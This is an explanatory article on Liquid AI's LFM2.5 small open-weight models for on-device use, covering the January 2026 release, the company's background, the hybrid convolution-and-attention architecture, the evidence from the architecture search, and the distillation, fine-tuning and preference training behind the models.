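# LFM2.5: Liquid AI's small open-weight models for on-device use

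## What did Liquid AI release in January 2026?

On January 5, 2026, Liquid AI released the first five models in LFM2.5, its series of small language models. It designed them to run on-device, meaning on the user's own phone, computer, car or other hardware rather than on a server. LFM stands for Liquid Foundation Model, and a foundation model is a general-purpose model that others adapt to their own tasks. Liquid AI is a Boston-area company that grew out of research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

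The five models each have between 1.2 and 1.6 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size, and these models are tiny by current standards. On the day of the release, Lisa Su, chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, said that one of her company's PC chips could run a model of 200 billion parameters locally.

Su brought Liquid AI's chief executive, Ramin Hasani, on stage to announce LFM2.5 during her opening keynote at CES, the annual electronics fair. (Rev's transcript, *AMD at CES 2026*, wrongly attributes Hasani's words to an earlier speaker, Greg Brockman of OpenAI.) Liquid AI released the models the same day on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and on LEAP, its own platform for putting models into iPhone and Android apps. All five are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the parameters, though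 the licence determines how they may be used.

### The five models

| Model | Parameters | Takes in | Puts out | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B-Base | 1.2 billion | Text | Text that continues the input | Further training by developers |
| LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct | 1.2 billion | Text | Text | General assistant, tool use |
| LFM2.5-1.2B-JP | 1.2 billion | Text | Text | Chat and translation in Japanese |
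| LFM2.5-VL-1.6B | 1.6 billion | Images and text | Text | Captions, reading documents, questions about a picture |
| LFM2.5-Audio-1.5B | 1.5 billion | Speech and text | Speech and text | Spoken conversation, transcription, reading aloud |

The first two differ only in training. A base model has learned to predict how a text continues, so it may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, since lists of questions are also common in its training text. An instruction-tuned model has had further training to treat the input as a request. Liquid AI made the other models in the release from the Base model, which it recommends only for projects that will retrain it heavily, such as a medical assistant or a system built on a company's private data. The vision and audio models add parts that handle images or sound to the language model, which serves as their backbone.

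All of the models process text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The text models can take 32,768 tokens at a time, a few dozen pages of English, and cover eight languages: English, Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. The audio model's Hugging Face page, Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-Audio-1.5B*, lists only English. The vision-language model returns only text, so it can't generate images. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-VL-1.6B* suggests captioning, visual question answering and text recognition as its main uses. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-JP* lists translation between English and Japanese as a use for the Japanese model. A sixth model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, followed later in January.

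Two companies joined the launch as partners to adapt LFM2.5 to neural processing units (NPUs), which are chips or parts of chips built specifically for neural-network arithmetic. AMD makes processors, and Nexa AI makes software for running models on local hardware. In the announcement's speed table, all the NPU results are for Qualcomm chips running Nexa's software. The table includes one AMD processor, but only with the model running on its CPU, the general-purpose part of the chip, so the announcement has no speed figure for an AMD NPU.

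### The company behind them

Hasani, Mathias Lechner, Alexander Amini and Daniela Rus, all from MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, founded Liquid AI in 2023. Liquid AI lists Hasani as chief executive, Lechner as chief technology officer and Amini as chief scientific officer. The company is named after liquid neural networks, a design the founders worked on that was inspired by the nervous system of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. LFM2.5 has a more conventional design than the name suggests. It uses both short convolutions, which mix each token with its near neighbours, and attention, the central component of the transformer models that the company set out to replace.

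Liquid AI raised a seed round of $37.5 million in 2023 at a valuation of $303 million, according to Latham & Watkins (2023), the law firm that advised on the deal. The investors included Samsung's venture arm and the Shopify co-founder Tobias Lütke. A year later, AMD led a $250 million round that valued the company at $2.3 billion, according to Maginative's *AMD Leads $250M Investment in Liquid AI, Betting on Worm-Inspired AI Architecture*. SiliconANGLE's *Liquid AI raises $250M led by AMD* (2024) puts the 2023 seed funding higher, at $46.6 million, which would bring the total to nearly $300 million. No later round is known.

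AMD was the lead investor, launch partner and keynote host. Everyone involved in the launch had a stake in the published speeds, although that doesn't make the speeds wrong.

Commercial use of Liquid AI's models is free for companies with less than $10 million in annual revenue, and larger ones pay, according to Liquid AI's *Text Models*. The company also sells custom deployments and paid access to its models over the internet. In November 2025 Liquid AI's *News and Updates* listed a multi-year partnership with Shopify, Lütke's company, for models that respond in under 20 milliseconds. By October 2026 Liquid AI was working with Mercedes-Benz on models for cars. It had also built Liquid Context, software for Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips that uses signals from a device to work out who the user is and what they are trying to do. Anthony (2026) reported this in *Liquid AI builds personal AI around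 device-level context*, based on an interview with the chief operating officer, Jeffrey Li.

LFM2.5 belongs to Liquid AI's second generation of models. The first generation came out on September 30, 2024, in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 3.1 billion and 40 billion parameters. Liquid AI has since deprecated all three. It announced LFM2 on July 10, 2025, with a new architecture and a narrower aim. *LFM2*, a conference abstract by Smith, describes the design problem as getting the best quality within fixed limits on delay and peak memory on phones, tablets and laptops. Liquid AI's launch post, *Introducing LFM2*, claimed that LFM2 ran twice as fast on CPUs as Alibaba's rival Qwen3 models. Vision, audio and larger models followed in the second half of 2025.

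LFM2.5 keeps LFM2's architecture and differs mostly in its training. Liquid AI increased the text used in pretraining, the first and longest part of training, from 10 trillion to 28 trillion tokens, and greatly expanded the reinforcement learning that follows. The series then grew well beyond its original sizes until Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026) announced its last member on October 13, 2026. Two weeks later, Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) announced the successor, which Hasani had promised from the same stage in January.

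### Why run a model on a device?

When most people use a language model, their phone sends the question to a data centre, where a very large model generates the answer and sends it back. A model with 1.2 billion parameters stores far less knowledge than those models, so there has to be another reason to use it.

Hasani gave three reasons at CES for running a model locally: "privacy, speed, and continuity." The text that the user types need not leave the device, there is no network delay, and the model keeps working without a connection. Cost is a fourth reason, and for a developer it may be the main one, because an app that calls a server pays for every request and its bill grows with use. Hugging Face's *Deploy local agents everywhere with LFM2.5-2.6B* (2026), about a later model in the series, describes the benefit as growth "without a cloud inference bill." The user supplies the hardware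 and battery power instead. Liquid AI also argues that serving everyone from the cloud is unworkable because of cost, power and delay, while nearly 2.2 billion devices capable of running a foundation model ship every year. The company sells models for those devices, and its figure describes a potential market, not existing use.

Memory is the first obstacle. Models normally store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so the Instruct model's 1.17 billion parameters take up about 2.3 gigabytes. A phone's memory must also hold the operating system and every open app. The standard remedy is quantization, which stores the parameters with fewer bits, though this lowers quality somewhat. At 4 bits each, the parameters need about 0.6 gigabytes. Liquid AI measured 719 megabytes in use when it tested a 4-bit version on a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra. Reasoning models of one to two billion parameters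 typically need more than a gigabyte, according to *Faster Reasoning at the Edge*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

The model responds in two stages, which run at different speeds. During prefill it processes the prompt, and it can work on many tokens at once. During decode it writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. On the Samsung phone's CPU, the Instruct model processed 335 tokens per second in prefill and generated 70 per second in decode. At those speeds, a 1,000-token prompt would mean a wait of about three seconds before the first word appeared, and a 100-token answer would take about another second and a half. Users mainly notice decode speed with short questions and prefill speed with long documents.

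Decode is slower than prefill because it is limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move from memory to the processor. The processor has to read nearly all the parameters again for every token it generates. With 0.6 gigabytes of parameters, generating 70 tokens per second means moving at least 40 gigabytes every second. In prefill, the processor reads the parameters once for a whole batch of prompt tokens. A faster processor therefore speeds up prefill much more than decode, while a smaller or more heavily quantized model speeds up decode directly.

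All this movement of data uses energy and produces heat. A phone usually has no fan and slows its processor when it gets too warm, so a speed measured over a few seconds may not last through a long session. The tests behind the January figures used only about 1,000 tokens of prompt and 100 of output. A phone also can't draw on extra capacity as a cloud service can, so whatever the model uses is unavailable to everything else on the phone. "The problem with devices is that you have fixed compute," Li said in the broadcast interview that Anthony wrote up.

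An agent that runs LFM2.5 locally can still send private data off the device. Liquid AI presents LFM2.5 as a component for agents, programs in which a model takes actions as well as answering. The model acts by writing requests in a fixed format, known as tool calls, which the surrounding software carries out, perhaps by searching the web or reading a calendar. When a request goes to an outside service, that service receives whatever the model put into it, which may include private text from elsewhere on the device. At CES, Hasani showed a design for a laptop agent that joins a sales meeting in the user's place, transcribes it, then analyses the user's email and drafts replies. "Everything is offline locally on the device," he said. The model's computation may be offline, but joining a remote meeting and sending email both require a connection.

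### What the company claims

The broadest claim in Liquid AI's announcement is that the Instruct model has "best-in-class results across knowledge, instruction following, math, and tool use benchmarks." Liquid AI compared it with five other models of roughly 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, from Meta, Google, IBM and Alibaba. On stage, Hasani said that LFM2.5 followed instructions better than DeepSeek's models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are much larger, but the announcement contains no scores for either.

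Liquid AI also says the models run extremely fast on CPUs and use little memory for their size. As evidence, its announcement gives a comparison on two devices with only one rival, Qwen3-1.7B, which has nearly 50% more parameters and would be slower for that reason alone.

The third claim, that the audio model is eight times faster than its predecessor, applies only to the detokenizer, the component that converts the model's output tokens into sound, according to details further down the same page. Conversations don't speed up by the same factor because the model still has to process speech and generate a reply.

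Liquid AI's licence restricts commercial use by companies with more than $10 million in annual revenue, although the announcement tells developers that they can download, fine-tune and deploy the models "without restrictions."

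## How does the LFM2.5 architecture work?

LFM2.5-1.2B has the same 16-layer design as LFM2-1.2B. Ten layers are gated short convolutions, which mix each token with the two just before it. The other six use grouped-query attention (GQA), which can draw on any earlier token in the 32,768-token context. Liquid AI's Hugging Face page for the older model, *LFM2 1.2B*, lists the same layer counts as the LFM2.5 page, which refers readers to Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) for details.

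The model combines short convolutions with attention to reduce computation. Attention takes more computation per token as the text gets longer, because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. A short convolution takes the same amount per token at any length. Much of what helps to predict the next word is in the few words before it, so convolutions can do much of the processing, leaving attention to retrieve information from further back. Liquid AI calls the attention layers a "small minority", which fits its 2.6-billion-parameter model (8 of 30 layers) better than this one, where they are more than a third.

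### One token's path through the model

The model first looks up the token in a table with 65,536 rows, one for each entry in its vocabulary. Each row is a vector of 2,048 numbers. The token's vector then passes through the 16 layers. The attention layers are the 3rd, 6th, 9th, 11th, 13th and 15th, so they are closer together towards the end.

Every layer has two parts. The first is a mixer, either a convolution or attention, which brings in information from other tokens. The second is a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. It uses a design called SwiGLU, which expands the vector from 2,048 numbers to 8,192 in two different ways, passes one version through a smooth nonlinear function, multiplies the two versions together and shrinks the result back to 2,048. Each part first rescales its input to keep the numbers in a stable range, then adds its output to the token's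 vector instead of replacing it. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with every row of the original table to score each possible next token.

These dimensions are enough to reconstruct the parameter count:

| Part of the model | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16 feed-forward networks | 16 × 3 × 2,048 × 8,192 | 805 million |
| 10 convolution mixers | 10 × (4 × 2,048² + 3 × 2,048) | 168 million |
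| 6 attention mixers | 6 × (2 × 2,048² + 2 × 2,048 × 512) | 63 million |
| Token table | 65,536 × 2,048 | 134 million |
| Total | | 1.17 billion |

The total matches the 1.17 billion on the LFM2.5 page. It counts the token table once because the model uses the same table for input and output, which is the default in Hugging Face's documentation of the LFM2 code. More than two-thirds of the parameters are in the feed-forward networks, which are the same kind as in ordinary transformers. Only the convolution mixers, which contain about a seventh of the parameters, are unusual.

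### The gated short convolution

A gate is a number, computed from the input, that multiplies another number to strengthen or weaken it. The convolution layer has two sets of gates, B and C, one before the convolution and one after. A single linear map turns the token's vector x into 6,144 numbers and splits them into B, C and the content to be mixed, h:

```
(B, C, h) = Linear_in(x)
y = B ⊙ h
z = Conv(y)
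output = Linear_out(C ⊙ z)
```

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors number by number. The convolution has a kernel of size 3, meaning that it combines three tokens: the current one, t, and the two before it. It treats each of the 2,048 positions in the vector, known as channels, separately:

```
z(t) = w0·y(t) + w1·y(t−1) + w2·y(t−2)
```

The weights w0, w1 and w2 are fixed once training ends, but B and C change with every token, which makes the layer respond to the content of the text.

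Here is a single channel with made-up numbers:

| | Two tokens back | One token back | Current token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content h | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Gate B | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| y = B × h | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Kernel weight | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Weight × y | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The last row adds up to 2.2. If the current token's gate C is 0.5, the channel's result is 0.5 × 2.2 = 1.1. If the middle token's gate B were 0, that token would contribute nothing and the result would be 0.8. The equations don't limit the gates to values between 0 and 1, so a gate can also amplify a value, as the gate of 2 does here, or reverse its sign. The convolution processes each of the 2,048 channels separately, and the final linear map then combines them.

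Each convolution layer carries information forward by at most two tokens, so all ten together could carry it at most 20 tokens, roughly the length of a sentence. Without the attention layers, a name in the previous paragraph could not affect the next word.

The short reach also means the layer needs little memory. To process the next token, it uses only the last few values of y for each channel. The Hugging Face code stores three per channel, which takes about 123 kilobytes for all ten layers at 16 bits per number. The layers use the same amount of memory after 30,000 tokens as after ten.

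### Attention and the KV cache

An attention layer computes query, key and value vectors from each token. Each query belongs to one of 32 heads, which run in parallel and can pick out different things. A head scores every token so far by taking the dot product of that token's key with the current token's query and dividing by 8, the square root of the vectors' dimension, 64. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted average of the tokens' values. A final linear map combines the outputs of all 32 heads.

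A convolution's kernel weights depend only on how far back each token is, while attention weights depend mainly on how well each token's key matches the query. An attention head can therefore retrieve a name from 20,000 tokens earlier as easily as from the previous line. To account for word order, the layer rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position (RoPE). It also rescales them before comparing them (QK-Norm), which keeps the attention scores from growing too large.

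The drawback is that the model must keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens, or else compute them again for each new one. This store is the KV cache. Grouped-query attention makes it smaller by giving the 32 query heads only eight sets of keys and values, so that four heads share each set. With 16-bit numbers, the calculation is:

```
2 (key and value) × 8 groups × 64 numbers × 2 bytes = 2,048 bytes per token per layer
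2,048 bytes × 6 attention layers                    = 12,288 bytes per token
12,288 bytes × 32,768 tokens                        = about 403 MB
```

If all 16 layers used grouped-query attention, a full context would take about 1.07 GB. Using convolutions in ten of the layers reduces this to 403 MB. The saving of about 670 MB is more than the model's parameters occupy at 4 bits each. Grouping saves even more, because the six attention layers alone would need 1.6 GB if each of the 32 heads had a separate key and value. But grouped-query attention is also common in rival models, so the saving from convolutions is the fair measure of LFM2.5's own design.

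With short prompts the benefit mostly disappears. At 1,000 tokens the cache takes 12 MB, against 33 MB for the all-attention version, and both are small next to the parameters. A convolution mixer has more parameters than an attention mixer, 16.8 million against 10.5 million, and the processor reads them for every token it generates. With 4-bit parameters and a 16-bit cache, a convolution layer moves less data than an attention layer only once the context passes about 1,500 tokens. Judging by data movement alone, the architecture should therefore help most with long documents and long conversations. Attention also requires more arithmetic, which grows with the square of the prompt's length during prefill.

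### How Liquid AI chose the layers

Liquid AI arrived at this mix through an automated search that it calls "hardware-in-the-loop", because it timed candidate models on real devices instead of estimating their speed. For mixing tokens, the candidates included:

- gated short convolutions with various kernel sizes
- sliding-window attention, which covers only a fixed number of recent tokens
- linear attention and state-space layers, such as Mamba and Mamba-2
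- grouped-query attention with various numbers of groups and head sizes

The search also varied the order of the layers, their number and the width of the feed-forward networks.

Linear attention and state-space layers are the main alternatives to Liquid AI's choice. Both compress the text so far into a summary of fixed size, which they update with each token. In Mamba-2, the summary is a matrix S, and the update is

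```
S(t) = γ(t)·S(t−1) + v(t)·k(t)ᵀ
```

where k and v are a key and a value, as in attention, and γ is a number between 0 and 1, computed from the input, that sets how much of the old summary to keep. Memory use stays constant and, unlike in a short convolution, information can in principle travel any distance. But a fixed-size summary can't hold every detail of a long text, so these layers are weak at retrieving exact facts.

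Most such layers already contain a short convolution, so Liquid AI tested both the full layers and the convolution alone to find out which part accounted for the layers' performance.

The *LFM2 Technical Report* describes how Liquid AI compared candidate architectures on quality, latency and memory. Liquid AI trained each candidate on a reference dataset and measured its quality on more than 50 internal evaluations. For latency, it measured the time to the first token, prefill speed, and the typical and near-worst time per token during decode. For memory, it measured peak use with contexts of 4,000 and 32,000 tokens. It discarded any candidate that exceeded its latency or memory limits, then ranked the rest by how far each one improved on the best combinations of quality, latency and memory found so far.

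Liquid AI tested candidate designs on the CPUs of a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra phone and a laptop-class AMD Ryzen HX 370 chip. The candidates ran at about 4 bits per parameter in ExecuTorch and llama.cpp, two programs for running models locally, and handled one request at a time. Liquid AI used graphics processors only for sanity checks, and it doesn't claim that the resulting design is the best one for graphics processors, NPUs or servers handling many users at once.

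An earlier method from the same company, STAR, relied on proxies. It judged quality by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts unseen text, and efficiency by the size of the KV cache. Liquid AI dropped both because they didn't reliably predict scores on actual tasks or speed and memory use on actual devices. It says this change made much more difference than the choice of search algorithm. (In its launch post for LFM2, Liquid AI still credited a modified STAR with finding the design. The technical report calls STAR an academic prototype.)

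Outside research supports the decision to measure speed directly. Huang, Fedorov and colleagues (2026) describe a similar search at Meta in *MobileLLM-Flash*. They compared 100 architectures on a Samsung Galaxy S25 and found that parameter count was a poor guide to which ones were faster, with a rank correlation of only 0.40, where 1 would be a perfect match. The number of arithmetic operations was only a slightly better guide, at 0.46 for prefill and 0.55 for decode.

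Liquid AI's objection to perplexity, that even the final value may not match performance on tasks, is less settled. Huang and colleagues judged quality by training loss, which is closely related to perplexity and which they regard as a reliable predictor of task performance. *Nemotron-Flash* (Fu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which describes NVIDIA's version of such a search, reports a rank correlation of 88.8% between perplexity after a short training run and after a full one. That justifies short runs, but it doesn't show whether the final perplexity predicts task performance.

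### Do state-space and linear-attention layers add nothing?

Liquid AI reports that gated short convolutions and a few attention layers are enough. Under the same limits on speed and memory, it says, adding state-space layers, linear attention or more convolutions didn't improve overall quality and usually made the model slower or made it use more memory. The company concludes that most of the benefit others have attributed to these layers comes from the short convolutions inside them.

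The technical report describes the search as an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes, but it has no ablation numbers. It gives dimensions, benchmark scores and speeds for the models Liquid AI released, but no scores, speeds or memory figures for the rejected candidates. It also doesn't say how many rejected candidates there were, how large they were, how long they trained or what limits they had to meet. Readers can't tell whether the state-space versions lost narrowly or badly, or whether they did better on some tasks and worse on others.

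The equal limits also matter a great deal, because a candidate with a slow layer has to save time elsewhere, for instance by having fewer parameters, which lowers its quality. A layer can be slow because of its mathematics or because nobody has yet written fast code for it on a phone's processor. Huang and colleagues suggest that hybrids with state-space layers may have lost Liquid AI's search automatically because they lacked optimized code. Liquid AI's own launch post gives some support to this, since it attributes the reliance on short convolutions partly to software libraries that are already optimized for them.

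JetBrains, which makes programming tools, had the same problem with a coding model. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), every hybrid it tried with Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, was substantially slower on short inputs and outputs than an attention-only model of the same size. JetBrains attributed this to immature software and expected the gap to shrink.

State-space layers aren't always slow on phones, though. In Liquid AI's speed tests, IBM's two smallest Granite hybrids, which combine attention with Mamba-2, ran faster than their attention-only counterparts on a Samsung phone but were slower on a laptop with 1,000-token prompts.

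*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best outside support for Liquid AI's view of quality. It compares an attention-only model with six hybrids in which every other layer used full attention. In three of the hybrids, the remaining layers used sliding-window attention, with a different window size in each. In the other three, they used different layers that keep a fixed-size summary, including Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet. All seven models predicted ordinary text about equally well. They differed at first on long documents, but the gaps shrank with more training.

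Qiao and colleagues then limited one type of layer at a time to roughly the last 2,000 tokens. Limiting full attention made predictions on long documents much worse, while limiting the other layers made little difference, even for those that could in theory carry information any distance. If full attention carries nearly all the long-range information, it makes sense to use the most efficient type of layer for the rest. But the experiment didn't include a hybrid whose other layers were only short convolutions, and its largest model had 0.66 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens, compared with 28 trillion for LFM2.5.

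*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) seems at first to show the opposite. The researchers switched off parts of two trained hybrid models and measured perplexity (lower is better). Removing the attention layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B raised perplexity from 7.6 to 625, while removing the linear-attention layers raised it to about 268,000. In Falcon-H1-0.5B, removing attention roughly tripled perplexity, while removing the Mamba-2 components multiplied it by 53.

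This shows that the finished models depend heavily on those layers, but not that a model trained without them would be worse. The Qwen comparison is also uneven, because it removed 18 linear-attention layers but only six attention layers, along with the feed-forward network in each. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 normally include a short convolution, so the experiment also removed the component that Liquid AI considers the useful one.

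NVIDIA's search challenges Liquid's design more directly, because it had a similar aim but produced a different design. Fu and colleagues let their search choose among attention, Mamba-2 and DeltaNet (another form of linear attention), and the winning design used all three. Against models adjusted to run at the same speed, it had a perplexity of 20.7, compared with 20.9 for DeltaNet alone and 21.4 for Mamba-2 with feed-forward networks. But they measured speed on a data-centre graphics processor, for which fast versions of these layers exist, and didn't include a plain short convolution among the options. The results of the two searches could both hold for the hardware each one used.

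*Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers* (2026) provides separate evidence that short convolutions are useful. It adds convolutions whose kernel weights depend on the input to models of 150 million to 2 billion parameters. Putting them after every linear map worked substantially better than putting them only on the queries, keys and values, and slowed training by at most 8%. However, these convolutions supplement attention, while LFM2.5's replace it in ten layers.

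Meta's results suggest that some layers may need no mixer at all. Huang and colleagues ran a search that could choose full attention, sliding-window attention or no attention for each layer. Skipping attention consistently beat the sliding window, as long as not too many layers in a row skipped it. They report that the resulting models are up to 1.8 times as fast as LFM2 in prefill, with comparable or better quality. Meta is a competitor and its models handle only 8,000 tokens, but it is still unclear from the comparison how much LFM2's convolutions contribute beyond saving compute.

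The evidence indicates that a few full-attention layers can handle long-range retrieval, and that short convolutions were a good choice for the other layers on the phone and laptop CPUs of 2025, with the software of the time. It doesn't prove Liquid AI's broader claim that the alternatives add nothing. When Liquid AI repeated the search for LFM3 on a much wider range of hardware, it replaced some of the convolutions with sliding-window attention.

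### What is left of the liquid networks?

In liquid time-constant networks, the design behind Liquid AI's name, each artificial neuron has a state y that changes continuously over time:

```
dy/dt = −(1/τ + F(x, y))·y + F(x, y)·A
```

Here x is the input, τ and A are constants, and F is a nonlinear function that the network learns. A time constant describes how quickly a system settles after a change. The time constant here is τ / (1 + τF), which depends on the input, so the networks are called "liquid". If τ is one second, the neuron settles in about a second when F is 0 and about a quarter of a second when F is 3.

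LFM2.5 has no such layer. It processes text in separate steps, without a differential equation, and its convolutions reach back two tokens whatever the input. It shares with liquid networks only the general idea of gates that depend on the input, and its gates are simpler because B and C are linear functions of the token's vector. The technical report cites liquid networks as an inspiration.

Liquid AI connects the old design to the new one through a broad category called linear input-varying (LIV) operators, which take a weighted sum of their inputs using weights that also depend on the input. The gated convolution is one such operator. In the worked example above, multiplying the gates and kernel weights together gives the three tokens overall weights of 0.1, 0.075 and 0.5, and different text would have produced different weights. Attention is also an LIV operator, since its softmax weights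 depend on the input. The LFM2.5 page calls the convolution layers "LIV convolution blocks", but the term "LIV" would also cover much of an ordinary transformer.

LFM2's convolution block resembles parts of two language-model designs from 2023, H3 and Hyena. H3 combined gates with a short-range and a long-range state-space layer. Hyena used a short convolution for the short-range part. LFM2 keeps the gates and the short convolution but leaves out the long-range part.

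Liquid AI's architecture search included two candidates based on its original idea, the liquid time-constant network. CfC is a faster successor to that network, and Liquid-S4 applies the same principle to a state-space layer. The final design uses neither.

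## How were the text and reasoning models trained?

Liquid AI has described LFM2's training in detail but LFM2.5's only in outline. The *LFM2 Technical Report*, which appeared a month before LFM2.5, gives data proportions, loss functions and many of the settings. *Introducing LFM2.5* gives little beyond the longer pretraining and the expanded reinforcement learning. Liquid AI probably reused much of the LFM2 recipe for LFM2.5, but it hasn't said which parts.

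| Stage | LFM2-1.2B | LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 10 trillion tokens, with proportions of languages and code | 28 trillion tokens, contents undisclosed |
| Mid-training | 1 trillion tokens of better text, including long documents | Undisclosed |
| Distillation | From a teacher with 7 billion parameters | Undisclosed |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.39 million examples, from easy to hard | Used, data undisclosed |
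| Preference training | About 700,000 conversations | Used, data undisclosed |
| Model merging | Five techniques tested | Undisclosed |
| Reinforcement learning | None | Several stages, tasks and rewards undisclosed |

It is also unknown whether Liquid AI trained LFM2.5 from scratch or started from LFM2's parameters, and how much computing power the training took. The company has disclosed more about its reasoning model, LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking.

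### Pretraining on 28 trillion tokens

LFM2 was pretrained on about 75% English text, 20% text in other languages and 5% code, with a context of 4,096 tokens. In half of the code examples, the model had to fill in a missing middle section, as a programming assistant does. Mid-training then used better and longer texts to extend the context to 32,768 tokens.

Liquid AI trained LFM2.5 on 28 trillion tokens, or about 24,000 for each of its 1.17 billion parameters. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, long the standard guide, recommended about 20 per parameter. But that ratio was meant to produce the best model from a fixed amount of training compute, when the model could be any size. On a phone, memory limits the model's size, so longer training is one of the few ways left to improve it, and it doesn't make the model slower to run.

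Labonne (2026), Liquid AI's head of pre-training, defended training on 28 trillion tokens in a talk, *Everything I Learned Training Frontier Small Models*. He reported that performance keeps improving with more tokens, even in LFM2.5-350M, a later model trained on the same number. He cited newer scaling laws that account for the compute needed to run a model as well as to train it. Using these laws, he calculated that 28 trillion tokens is still too few for the 350M model.

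The evidence in the talk doesn't fully support the claim, because Labonne compared the finished versions of LFM2-350M and LFM2.5-350M, which also differ in their post-training. Any comparison between the two 1.2B models has the same problem, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the additional 18 trillion tokens contributed.

The figure counts tokens processed, so a page used twice in training counts twice. Despite the additional text, LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking has a knowledge cutoff of mid-2024, according to Liquid AI. The company used even more tokens for later models, with about 34 trillion for LFM2.5-2.6B, according to Hugging Face, and 38 trillion for the model described in Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-8B-A1B*.

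### Learning from a teacher's 32 likeliest tokens

Liquid AI trained LFM2 using knowledge distillation, in which a smaller model, the student, learns to match the probabilities that a larger one, the teacher, gives to the possible next tokens. The teacher was an internal model of 7 billion parameters from Liquid AI's first generation. Its probabilities give the student information that is missing from the text, which shows only the token that came next. For example, the sentence "The cat sat on the mat" doesn't show that "floor" would have been a much better guess for the last word than "seven".

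Liquid AI used only the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position, out of a vocabulary of 65,536. Storing the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at 10 trillion positions would take about 1.3 exabytes, at 16 bits per probability. Storing only the top 32 probabilities and the IDs of their tokens would take about 1.3 petabytes, a thousandth as much.

The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, has two parts:

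```
loss = KL(Bern(P) ‖ Bern(Q))  +  P · τ² · KL(p ‖ q)
```

P and Q are the total probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the 32 tokens. Bern(P) is the two-outcome distribution that gives probability P to those tokens as a group and 1 − P to all the others. p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities within the 32, rescaled to sum to 1 and then adjusted by a temperature, τ. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of a·ln(a/b) over all outcomes, where a and b are the probabilities that the two distributions give to an outcome. It is zero when the distributions match and grows as they differ more.

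Here is an example with three tokens instead of 32, made-up probabilities and τ = 1:

| | mat | floor | sofa | All three | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Student | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Teacher, rescaled | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.111 | 1 | |
| Student, rescaled | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.143 | 1 | |

```
Total:  0.9·ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.3)              = 0.116
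Split:  0.667·ln(0.667/0.429) + 0.222·ln(0.222/0.429)
        + 0.111·ln(0.111/0.143)                        = 0.121
Loss:   0.116 + 0.9 × 0.121                            = 0.225
```

To reduce the loss, the student has to move probability from the rest of the vocabulary to these three tokens and give "mat" a higher probability than "floor".

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, so less likely tokens count for more. At τ = 2, the teacher's split of 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11 becomes 0.50, 0.29 and 0.21. Liquid AI applies the temperature only within the 32 tokens, because applying it to the whole vocabulary would make the loss unstable. The stored teacher distribution covers only those 32 tokens, while a high temperature would spread the student's probability over all 65,536. At very high temperatures the divergence would approach ln(65,536/32), or about 7.6, however good the student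 is, and the loss, which multiplies the divergence by τ², would grow without limit.

The distillation loss doesn't depend on how the teacher ranks tokens outside its top 32. Liquid AI combines it with the ordinary next-token loss, which trains the model to predict the actual text. The technical report doesn't give the temperature or the weight of each loss. It also doesn't compare LFM2 with a version trained without a teacher, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

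### Fine-tuning from easy to hard

Supervised fine-tuning turned the base model into an assistant by training it to imitate good answers. Liquid AI trained the 1.2B model on 5.39 million examples from 67 sources, going through the full set three times. General material made up 27%, instruction following 17%, answering from supplied documents 13%, tool use 10% and mathematics 7%. About 80% of the data was in English, and the rest was divided equally among the seven other languages.

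People first checked a sample of each source. Language models then scored the answers, and filters removed refusals, clichés, duplicates and anything close to a benchmark question. The most data was cut by removing examples that meant nearly the same thing as others. Each fine-tuning run used eight Nvidia H100 processors, which makes it affordable to try many data mixtures.

Liquid AI also sorted the examples from easiest to hardest. It gave questions with checkable answers to 12 language models, from 350 million to 235 billion parameters, and scored each question by the share of models that answered it correctly, so a question that nine models answered correctly scored 0.75. Liquid AI then trained another model to predict these scores from the prompt alone, and used its predictions to order the examples.

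Starting with easy examples is meant to give a small model a foundation before it trains on problems that need several steps. The technical report links this ordering to the 2.6B model's results in mathematics, but doesn't compare it with training on the same examples in random order.

### Preference training that allows for length

Fine-tuning gives a model examples of good answers but not of its own bad ones. For the next stage, Liquid AI took about a million conversations and had the fine-tuned model write five responses to each. A jury of language models scored these responses along with any already in the data. The best became the "chosen" response and the worst the "rejected" one. For instruction following, Liquid AI also had AI revise the chosen responses. After filtering, about 700,000 conversations remained.

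The training method is a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes chosen responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. It measures how far the model has shifted towards a response y since the start of this stage:

```
r(y) = β · ln(probability of y now / probability of y at the start)
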